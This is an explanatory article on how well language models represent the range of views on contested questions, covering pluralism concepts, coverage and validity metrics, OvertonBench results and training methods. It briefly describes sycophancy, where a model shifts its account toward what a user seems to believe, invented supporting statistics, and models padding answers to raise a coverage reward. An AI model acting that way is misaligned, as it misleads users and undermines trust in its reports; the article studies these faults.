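# How reliable are the viewpoints that language models generate on contested questions?

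## What would make a set of generated viewpoints reliable?

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked whether a country should raise its minimum wage or allow assisted dying, a model will set out several positions, with reasons for each. People read such answers to learn what others think, to prepare for an argument or to make up their own minds. These questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them because they hold different values, the evidence is unsettled, or both. A viewpoint is a position together with the reasons its holders give for it.

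A set of generated viewpoints can go wrong in several unrelated ways. It can leave out a view that a third of the public holds. It can include that view but give reasons that none of its holders would offer. It can also describe everyone's views fairly but support the descriptions with an invented statistic. To be reliable, a set therefore has to meet several standards at once.

### How a language model writes

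Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict how each passage continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening "Cities should ban cars because they", it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, perhaps 20% to "pollute" and 3% to "kill". The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random choice, called sampling, is one reason the same question can produce different answers.

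A model trained only to predict text continues documents, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, the model writes the Assistant's next turn, and training adjusts the model to make those turns more helpful and accurate. Human preferences often guide this adjustment. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards outputs that fit people's preferences and penalises those that do not (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

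A model always answers contested questions under some set of instructions, and these also shape its answer. A system prompt is text that the business running a chatbot places before every conversation; Fortune (2025) called it "always-on instructions". A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular person, such as a retired bus driver or a member of a religious group. Either can completely change an answer to a contested question. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes balanced treatment of controversial topics only a default. A business can switch it off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

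Language models can easily produce fluent text on every side of a dispute. Marks and colleagues point out that predicting how a web forum discussion continues requires modelling the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing. If a thread about a parking ban includes a furious shopkeeper and a patient cyclist, pre-training rewards the model for continuing either one, so it learns to argue both for and against the ban. A person who can state an opponent's case well has usually had to read or listen to learn it, so a well-put case is some evidence that the writer knows the other side. That inference is much weaker for a model. Training does push its output towards what people write, which counts in its favour. But what people write online is not a representative sample of what people think, and a reason can sound plausible even if it isn't why anyone holds the view.

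### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

In a hypothetical case, a council is considering a ban on private cars, and a resident asks a chatbot, "Should a city ban cars from its centre?"

Some of the disagreement in that city is about facts, such as whether shops would lose customers and whether the traffic would vanish or move to the next neighbourhood. Somebody could in principle find out, even if nobody has yet. Some of the disagreement is about values, and traffic counts can't settle it. Two residents might agree that a ban would add fifteen minutes to a commute and remove most of the noise, and still disagree about whether that is a good trade. Most of the arguments people make mix facts and values. Whether the ban is unfair to disabled people, for example, depends on how many disabled residents could still reach the centre and on what a city owes to those who could not.

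When a question mixes facts and values, a generated answer can go wrong in two ways. It can treat the whole question as a matter of taste and present a false claim about shop takings as one more perspective, or it can treat the question as a technical one that studies have answered and present someone's values as findings. A careful answer separates the facts from the values, with a question such as "If takings fell by a tenth, would the quiet be worth it?"

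Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, draw a similar but not identical distinction between correct and reasonable answers. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, *or* if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Suppose a quarter of a city's residents wrongly believe that exhaust fumes are harmless. The evidence doesn't support the belief, but its popularity makes it reasonable under this definition unless a designer adds a further restriction, which the definition allows. Counting supporters seems a sensible way to decide which views deserve a mention in a dispute about values, but not in a dispute about facts. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should try to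 represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". If empirical consensus means agreement among those who have studied the matter, the belief about fumes does not qualify as a live option, however many people share it.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also gave the field the terms Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism to describe how a model should handle disagreement. Later surveys such as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still use them.

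Under Overton pluralism, a model presents all reasonable viewpoints in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question $x$, the window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers, and the model succeeds when its response includes every answer in $W(x)$ and no others. Asked whether to ban cars, such a model presents the cases for a full ban, a partial ban and no ban.

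Steerable pluralism means that a model can answer faithfully from a viewpoint that someone asks it to take. A changed answer is weak evidence of this, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, insist. Suppose a model favours the car ban in 60% of its answers. A persona prompt then tells it to answer as a suburban driver over 65, and the figure drops to 5%. Among real drivers of that description, 40% favour the ban. The model has responded strongly to the prompt, and it has gone from 20 points away from those drivers to 35 points away. Wu and Bodhwani write the test as a difference between two distances:

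$$\text{gain} = d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}$$

Here $d_{\text{before}}$ is the distance between the model's usual spread of answers and the spread of opinion in the group, and $d_{\text{after}}$ is the same distance after a prompt names the group. A positive result means the prompt moved the model towards the group. In the example, the result is 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15, so the prompt moved the model away from the group and produced a caricature.

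Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers, sampled repeatedly, divide as opinion divides in a population. If 70% of residents favour the ban, about 70 answers in 100 should favour it. A researcher who wants to try out a survey on a simulated public needs this property, and she also has to specify which public. Wu and Bodhwani show why with a hypothetical case. Two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. Its figure for the whole population is 0.5, which is correct, but its figure for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

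These goals can conflict. In a city where 95% of people favour the ban, a distributionally pluralistic model argues against it in one answer out of twenty. An Overton-pluralistic model includes the opposing case every time, if 5% support is enough to make a view reasonable. The Overton kind is better for someone who asks once and reads one answer, as most people do when they put a contested question to a chatbot. Research has concentrated on the other kinds of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the works that met their criteria by goal and counted 4 entries for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional.

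### Coverage and validity

Testing an Overton-style answer begins with a list of what people in fact think. Suppose a survey of the invented city turns up six viewpoints:

- ban all private cars, for clean air and safe streets;
- ban them, with exemptions for disabled people and deliveries;
- charge drivers a fee instead;
- improve the buses first and decide afterwards;
- leave the streets open, because shops and their staff depend on drivers;
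- leave the streets open, because a council has no business telling people how to travel.

The chatbot's answer contains four viewpoints: the full ban, the ban with exemptions, the worry about shops, and a daily lottery for entry permits. The answer presents the lottery as a popular compromise, but no resident supports it.

Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for such a case. Write $O_H$ for the set of viewpoints that people hold and $O_M$ for the set that the model states:

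$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|} \qquad\qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that the model generates, and validity is the share of generated viewpoints that people hold. In the example, people hold six viewpoints, the model generates four, and three appear in both sets, so coverage is 3/6 and validity is 3/4.

Because the denominators differ, a long list can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that listed twenty distinct viewpoints, including all six real ones, would have coverage of 6/6 and validity of 6/20, and its reader couldn't tell the six real viewpoints from the fourteen invented ones. A model that offered only the full ban would score 1/1 on validity and 1/6 on coverage. Anyone who publishes only one of the two numbers can make a model look good by asking it for longer or shorter answers.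 Repetition also distorts the count. Ten entries that reword three real viewpoints would appear to have a validity of 10/10 but cover only three of the six, so evaluators have to remove duplicates before counting.

The fractions are less exact than they look, because somebody has to supply the list of six viewpoints and decide whether "ban cars because of asthma" and "ban cars because of accidents" count as one or two. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar replies and perhaps requiring a minimum level of support. If the minimum were 10% and only 8% of residents objected to the ban on grounds of liberty, that objection would drop off the list, and the chatbot's coverage would rise from 3/6 to 3/5 even though its answer hadn't changed. Anyone who applies the idea to real answers, using a measure such as the OvertonScore, has to make the same choices.

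### Fidelity, facts, balance, stability and calibration

Coverage requires only that a viewpoint appear. Reliability also requires fidelity, which is the match between a model's account of a viewpoint and what its holders think and say. The chatbot's answer describes the worry about shops as "Some residents value the convenience of driving." A shopkeeper who opposes the ban would not recognise her view in that sentence. She sells paint and timber to customers who come in vans, and she expects to close within a year. Anthropic's standard for Claude is passing the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support". Fidelity applies to reasons as well as positions, and Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can reproduce how often people give each answer without having recovered why they give it.

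The supporting facts need a separate check. The answer's case for the ban includes the claim that shop takings rose by 30% in the town of Eastmere after it closed its streets to cars, but no such town exists. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is called a confabulation or, more commonly, a hallucination. Current systems still produce them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A viewpoint can also be faithful to what people believe without being true. Suppose many opponents of the ban believe that it will keep ambulances out, although the council's plan exempts them. A faithful account has to include this belief because it is part of why they object, but to be truthful it also has to mention the exemption.

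Balance is harder to define. An answer that gives supporters of the ban three paragraphs with figures, and opponents one sentence that begins "Critics claim", includes every viewpoint but is still lopsided. The opposite fault is false balance, where the idea that exhaust fumes are harmless gets the same space and tone as the medical evidence against it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating next to each view how much support or certainty it has. That helps, but it doesn't settle whether to weight views equally, by how many people hold them, or by the strength of the evidence. Evidence seems the right guide for the factual parts of a dispute. For the rest, Wu and Bodhwani think developers can defensibly either reflect current opinion or bring neglected arguments forward, as long as they state which they are doing.

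If the resident asks again, mentioning that she cycles to work, and the shopkeeper's objection disappears from the new answer, the answer is unstable. Sampling alone will change the wording, which is harmless, but the set of viewpoints, the facts and the weight each view receives should stay the same. A shift towards what the user seems to believe or want is called sycophancy, and it is easy to confuse with steerability. A user who asks for the cyclists' case should get it, but merely mentioning a bicycle should not change the account she receives.

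The last criterion is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The answer contains the sentence "A ban will certainly reduce traffic in the surrounding streets", although the evidence on this point in this city is thin. Researchers can measure calibration by checking, for example, whether about nine in ten of the claims to which a model attaches 90% confidence turn out true. Calibration is harder to apply to value judgements, because nobody has an agreed way to check whether they are right. It still applies to factual claims about who holds which values, such as "Most residents would accept a ban with exemptions", which a poll could show to be false.

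## How much of the range of public opinion does one answer cover?

To measure coverage, researchers need a list of the viewpoints people hold and a way to decide which of them an answer contains. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on members of the public for both. In their test, OvertonBench, they put 60 contested questions to 1,208 US participants and eight language models, then asked the participants how well each model's answer represented their own view. On average, an answer satisfied the holders of about 39% of the viewpoints.

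### From votes to viewpoints

Fifteen of the questions come from Model Slant, a study of political bias in language models, and concern American policy disputes such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of prompts from people around the world, and include "Is piracy theft?" and "Do you believe in God?"

Each participant received three questions at random, so about 60 people answered each one. A participant first wrote her opinion in a few sentences at most. She then read the eight models' answers and rated each from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, she voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten of the other participants' opinions.

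The researchers used those votes to determine what counts as a viewpoint, with an algorithm adapted from Polis, an online system for public consultation. The algorithm treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for neutral, and groups people whose rows are similar. In a vote on the car ban, two residents who both agree with "exempt the delivery vans" and both disagree with "leave the streets alone" would probably land in the same group, even if their own statements had no words in common. The algorithm sets the number of groups as it runs, by splitting off people who are far from every existing group and merging groups that are nearly the same. The researchers kept the settings that separated the groups most cleanly.

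Each group then stands for one viewpoint. The method is attractive because participants decide which opinions belong together, whereas a language model might group two positions that their holders consider very different. The groups also look coherent, since people approved on average 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. However, this isn't an independent check of coherence, because the same votes produced the groups.

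### Scoring an answer

A viewpoint counts as covered if its group's average rating is at least 4, which on this scale means "mostly represented". The average is a practical substitute for the underlying definition, which is that an answer covers a viewpoint when a majority of its holders feel that it represents them. The two can disagree. If six of a group's ten members rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 1, the average is 3.4, and the viewpoint is counted as missing although most of its holders felt fully represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried cut-offs between 3.6 and 3.9. The same three models still ranked highest, but typically about five of the 28 possible pairs of models changed order.

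A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{OvertonScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Coverage}(x_i)$$

This counts a view with three supporters as heavily as one with forty. A weighted variant adds up the shares of participants who hold the covered viewpoints. If $p_y$ is the share who hold viewpoint $y$, and $c_y$ is 1 if the answer covers it and 0 if it doesn't, then

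$$\text{Coverage}_W(x) = \sum_{y} p_y\, c_y$$

One question asked whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and the votes produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers two of them. About 61% of participants held the first, that stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5% held the second, a mixed position that accepts some regulation but affirms the right to own guns. The answer's unweighted coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is about 0.66. The weighted figure is more useful to a reader who wants to know what most people think, and the unweighted figure is more useful to one looking for arguments she hasn't met.

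OpenAI's o4-mini actually received these scores on the question. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints. Even the large group in favour of stricter laws rated each of those seven answers below 4 on average.

### Results for eight models

The scores below include an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political | 45 from PRISM | All 60, weighted |
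|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

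The overall scores are close together, ranging from 0.35 to 0.41 according to the paper's abstract. In the first column, only Gemma 3's score differs by a statistically significant amount from the average of the eight models, and it is lower. The ranking also depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 comes last on politics and first on the PRISM questions, while o4-mini comes first on politics and second last on PRISM. Every model scored lower on politics, perhaps partly because the political questions split participants into more groups, an average of 9.6 compared with 7.1 for the PRISM questions.

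Weighting by popularity raises the average to 0.48, which is still low. Almost all the models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

Different models satisfy different people. If a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one of the eight answers reached a rating of 4 among its holders, the unweighted score rises to about 0.69 and the weighted score to about 0.77. Someone who asked all eight models and read every answer would still miss about three viewpoints in ten. One long answer combining all eight might not score 0.69, because nobody rated such an answer, and a participant might feel less well represented if her view took up one paragraph out of twenty.

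### Replacing the participants with a judge

Repeating a study of this size for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict the ratings. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and her ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict her rating of the eighth. On the 15 political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 of a point on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging her other seven ratings.

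The main result reported for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the models. The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, recalculated the ranking, did the same for each of the other models and averaged the results. A high correlation is easy to reach this way because seven of the eight models keep their human scores in every comparison. When all eight are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge scored at 0.329 against a human score of 0.226, moving it from seventh place to first. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

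The researchers then used the judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of any model. The human scores on these questions span only 0.14, so an error the size of Claude's would move a model most of the way up or down the table. The predictions give no sign that the newer models had solved the problem, but they are too rough to show which of the three was best. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the judge, but the human study provides no such check for these three models.

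### What a low score means

A model's answer may cover few viewpoints because the model never learned the others or because the prompt didn't ask for them. The eight models in OvertonBench probably weren't asked for several views, since the paper prints no such instruction and leaves the best ways of eliciting more pluralistic answers to future work. Its answers to the political questions came from the Model Slant team, which wanted responses like those typical users might see, according to Stanford's business school. Instructions can change the answers. In the Model Slant project, a simple request for neutrality made them seem less left-leaning, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The OvertonBench scores are therefore best read as measuring the range of views that models from 2024 and 2025 gave without being asked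 for several.

The rating question measures whether participants feel represented, which is different from whether the answer includes their view. On a question about carbon emissions, a poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues shows 49 participants who wanted strict rules, 8 who wanted companies left alone and 3 who wanted regulation balanced against economic cost. The answer from o4-mini argued for strict rules and covered only the first group, for an unweighted score of 0.33 and a weighted score of 0.82. Llama 4 Maverick recommended "a balanced approach" and covered only the three people who wanted a balance, for scores of 0.33 and 0.05. The poster also includes a hypothetical answer that sets out all three positions and scores a perfect 1.0, but no participant rated an answer like that. A supporter of strict rules who read a fair paragraph on her own view, followed by two equally fair paragraphs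 on views she rejects, might well rate the answer a 3. If so, no answer can get a perfect score, and some of the low scores belong to answers that did mention the views counted as missing.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reused the benchmark with an automated judge in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, and found that the original instructions often favour an answer that takes one side over an answer that presents several. The human results are consistent with that. On the political questions, o4-mini had the best coverage, yet it ranks as the second most politically slanted model in Model Slant. Across the models, more neutral answers tended to have lower coverage (a correlation of −0.41), although with so few models this could easily be chance.

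*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (2026), a study of medical decisions, shows more clearly how much the criterion matters. When a mention was enough, models covered an average of 0.86 of the values relevant to a clinical case. When the score also depended on how evenly the answer covered those values, the average fell to 0.61. OvertonBench's criterion, "mostly represented", is stricter than a mention, so its 39% would probably be larger if a mention were enough.

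The list of viewpoints also has weaknesses. With 60 people per question, a view that 1% of the public holds has about a 45% chance of appearing. If it does appear, it can count as much in the unweighted score as a view held by many, because the algorithm could form groups of one. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 by covering one viewpoint of four, and the weighted score of 0.017 implies that only one participant held this viewpoint. On the carbon question, the full results list four groups where the poster shows three, and the weighted scores fit a fourth group of one person, which lowers o4-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.25. The votes are also sparse. If two participants each vote on ten statements out of sixty at random, they have fewer than two in common on average, which is little evidence that they think alike. The difference between the 19 viewpoints found on firing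 government workers and the 3 on trans rights therefore deserves little weight. The weighted score is less affected by this uncertainty in the grouping because tiny groups barely change it. A later benchmark, PLURALEVAL, avoids groups by breaking people's written responses into separate claims (*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026)).

OvertonScore also measures only coverage and has no counterpart to validity. An answer can include a dozen positions that nobody holds, or run to ten pages, without lowering its score unless irritated participants rate it lower. This is tolerable when comparing finished models but more serious when developers train a model to maximise coverage, because training tends to produce faults that the measure doesn't penalise.

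### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues, in work from February 2026, trained small open models to give several viewpoints even when the user doesn't ask for them. They used reinforcement learning. For each question the model writes a batch of answers, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer contains a list of one-sentence perspectives, which the program scores, and a readable summary for the user. The reward has three parts:

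$$R = R_{\text{coverage}} + R_{\text{uniqueness}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Coverage is worth up to 1.5 points and depends on how many of the question's reference perspectives appear in the list. A smaller model compares sentences by meaning. Two sentences match only if each is the other's closest match, which prevents one vague sentence from matching several perspectives. Uniqueness is worth up to 0.3 points and falls when entries repeat each other. Correct formatting is worth up to 0.2 points.

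Suppose a question has ten reference perspectives and the model lists eight distinct ones, five of which match a reference. The reward is 1.4: 0.9 for covering half the references, 0.3 for avoiding repeats and 0.2 for the format. If the model then adds twelve more distinct perspectives that match no reference, the total is still 1.4, because the reward discourages repeated perspectives but not unmatched ones.

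The uniqueness term keeps length under control. When Fu and colleagues trained a version without it, the answers kept growing as the model wrote more to raise its coverage. With the term, length levelled off, and the small trained models' summaries averaged between 314 and 349 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, prompted to give several perspectives, averaged 897 tokens.

The perspectives in the training data are language models' ideas of what people might think, although Fu and colleagues call them "human reference perspectives". They come from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a ChatGPT model wrote down the values, rights and duties that bear on everyday situations and human annotators reviewed them. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and had another model, Qwen3-14B, write extra entries where too few remained, which people again checked. The result was 30,781 situations with at least five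 perspectives each. Reviewers can remove a bad entry, but they are much less likely to notice a view that is missing. The trained models produce perspectives in the same style. Asked whether to play video games when there is no work to do, one of them lists ten perspectives, including a right to privacy, which it is hard to imagine a person raising.

Training produced large gains on new situations from the same dataset. A separate program estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how fully each answer expressed the reference perspectives. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 21.0 when asked only for analysis, 27.3 when asked for multiple perspectives and 47.2 after training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked for multiple perspectives.

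The improvement was smaller on the OvertonBench questions. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 with prompting to 0.428, below GPT-5.4's 0.441. GPT-5.4 had scored lower than the trained model on the first test, so some of the trained model's advantage there probably came from learning how the dataset phrases things.

No person rated these OvertonBench answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the ratings under new instructions, which gave credit if an answer contained at least one clear perspective matching the participant's opinion. The figures therefore can't be compared with the human scores in the table. They do offer some evidence about what happens when a user asks for several views, and GPT-5.4 still covered less than half of the viewpoints. But the prompt asked for "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", which are angles on a topic more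 than positions people hold. A model could follow it on gun control by discussing the history and economics, and never state what a gun owner wants or why. A prompt that asked for the main positions and people's reasons for holding them might well do better.

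## Why do the viewpoints a model generates resemble one another?

In OvertonBench, the pooled answers of eight models still missed about three viewpoints in ten. Different models tend to give similar answers, which limits what pooling adds, and a single model's repeated answers also tend to be similar. Much of this resemblance comes from training. Some people's views appear more often than others' in the training text, people who rate answers prefer ones that sound familiar, and training on their ratings makes common answers even more common.

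### From familiar text to sharper probabilities

Pre-training teaches a model to give a high probability to whatever appears often in its training text. If cyclists in the invented city post about the car ban ten times as often as shopkeepers, a model learns mostly from cyclists, even if the two groups are the same size.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found a simple case in which a model's output follows the proportions of its training text. They counted the names of US states in RedPajama, a public collection of pre-training text, and asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with probabilities. The two distributions were close. The test didn't cover opinions, though, and it doesn't show whose opinions the text over-represents.

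Raters add a second skew. Zhang and colleagues studied HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and calculated each answer's probability under a base model, which has had only pre-training. Raters tended to score the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimated weight of this preference, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no preference. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and link it to psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Some of it may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, since equally correct answers can still differ in quality.

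The effect on the model follows from a short derivation. Take a single prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to it. Apart from a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels later, the rating is

$$R(y) = M(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

where $M(y)$ is the answer's real merit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a new distribution $q$ that earns high ratings without moving too far from the base model:

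$$\max_{q}\; \sum_{y} q(y)\,R(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The KL term measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its rating:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Putting the first equation into this one turns the typicality term into an extra power of $p(y)$:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{M(y)/\beta}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$$

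If several answers have equal merit, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Among those answers, training only raises the base model's probabilities to the power $\gamma$, which is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

Suppose a base model argues for a full car ban in 50% of its answers, for a fee in 30% and for better buses in 20%, and raters think the three cases equally good. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, so each share is squared. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives new shares of about 66%, 24% and 11%. A higher $\gamma$ would favor the ban much more strongly.

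| Viewpoint | Base model | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all private cars | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Charge drivers a fee | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Improve the buses first | 20% | 11% | 1% |

The viewpoints always stay in the same order, and none disappears entirely. But the chance of seeing the case for buses at least once in ten answers falls from 89% with the base model to about 9% at a power of 5.

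The measured values of $\alpha$ aren't enough to calculate the power for a real model. They are based on an average per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and $\beta$ depends on the developer's settings. The formula also treats an answer that sets out all three positions as a single $y$, and if raters like that answer, training makes it more common. Sharpening can therefore make answers more alike even as each one covers a wider range of positions.

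### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Typicality bias can't be the only cause, because variety falls before any rater compares two answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this in Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They had the copies continue poems, and the base model scored 45.4 on a diversity scale from 0 to 100. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, cut the score by about half, to 20.8, and training on preferences cut it by about half again, to 10.8.

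Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same progression on a more artificial task. They told a model to choose among options with stated probabilities and repeated the request 200 times. When the probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, GPT-4o chose the options about 98%, 2% and 1% of the time. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. For OLMo 2, another open model with published stages, the average error across five such targets rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. More pre-training on computer code did not make a different model worse at the task, so the loss seems to come from turning a model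 into an assistant, not from extra training in general.

Formatting may contribute too. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers dividing a chat into turns narrow a model's answers, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. The loss of variety is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more variety than the target on some datasets.

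### How alike are the answers?

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The paper gives details for 25 of the models. To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated a similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

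When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared whole phrases when describing a phone case.

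These figures look less dramatic beside a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but described this as only a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Among all same-request pairs, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same chatty style, but not all of it.

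Counting ideas directly avoids the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People might often choose that metaphor too, since it has been in use since antiquity. The researchers tried to find out by collecting metaphors from paid participants, but gave up when they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

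### Models compared with people

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compares model responses with human ones on thinking of unusual uses for objects, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A human response counts as covered if the embedding of at least one model response lies within a set distance of its own. The benchmark is how well a second group of people, the same size as the model's sample, covers the same human responses.

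The second group covered about 89% of the first group's responses on every task. Five open models covered an average of 35% on object uses, 39% on words and 47% on fan fiction. More random sampling raised the averages to between 50% and 55%, but even the models' pooled answers covered less than a single group of people did. At least 94% of the models' responses on each task lay within the human range, compared with 90% to 93% of the second group's, so the models' responses were rarely strange. The models mostly missed the unusual human responses, which in the fan fiction more often had fragmentary prose or characters from outside Harry Potter's world.

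The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the tasks asked for opinions. The pattern would be worrying if it also held for opinions, because models would then leave out people who oppose a car ban for uncommon reasons.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. Its measure has the same form as coverage, but uses a list of valid answers instead of a sample of viewpoints people hold. The paper separates *accessible* diversity, which appears under ordinary prompting, from *latent* diversity, which appears when someone keeps asking for new answers and rules out the old ones.

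When the researchers asked models ten times for a text about a well-known member of some profession, the models gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. All ten models together named only 2% to 24% of the people on the matching Wikipedia lists, depending on the profession. When the profession was physicist, they very often chose Einstein. When models were asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they gave Euclid's proof every time, though mathematicians know at least 200 others.

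Asking for several names at once, or for alternatives in follow-up messages, produced more valid names from every model. But under repeated requests, 22% of rounds added no new valid name, and some models began inventing people or naming ones who didn't qualify. Pressing a model for a seventh or eighth position on the car ban could well raise coverage and lower validity in the same way.

### Did training remove anything worth keeping?

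Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, took a more favourable view of the lost variety, arguing that post-training mostly removes poor answers and combines the useful content of several short answers into one long one. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, taking five answers per question from each version.

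The chat model's answers shared more vocabulary with one another than the base model's did, but they were also about eleven times as long. The base model usually argued for yes or for no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues then used GPT-4 to identify what the chat answers had left out on a second set of 50 open-ended questions. Base answers that contained material missing from the chat answer were usually unhelpful. The researchers concluded that the model had shifted from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several views.

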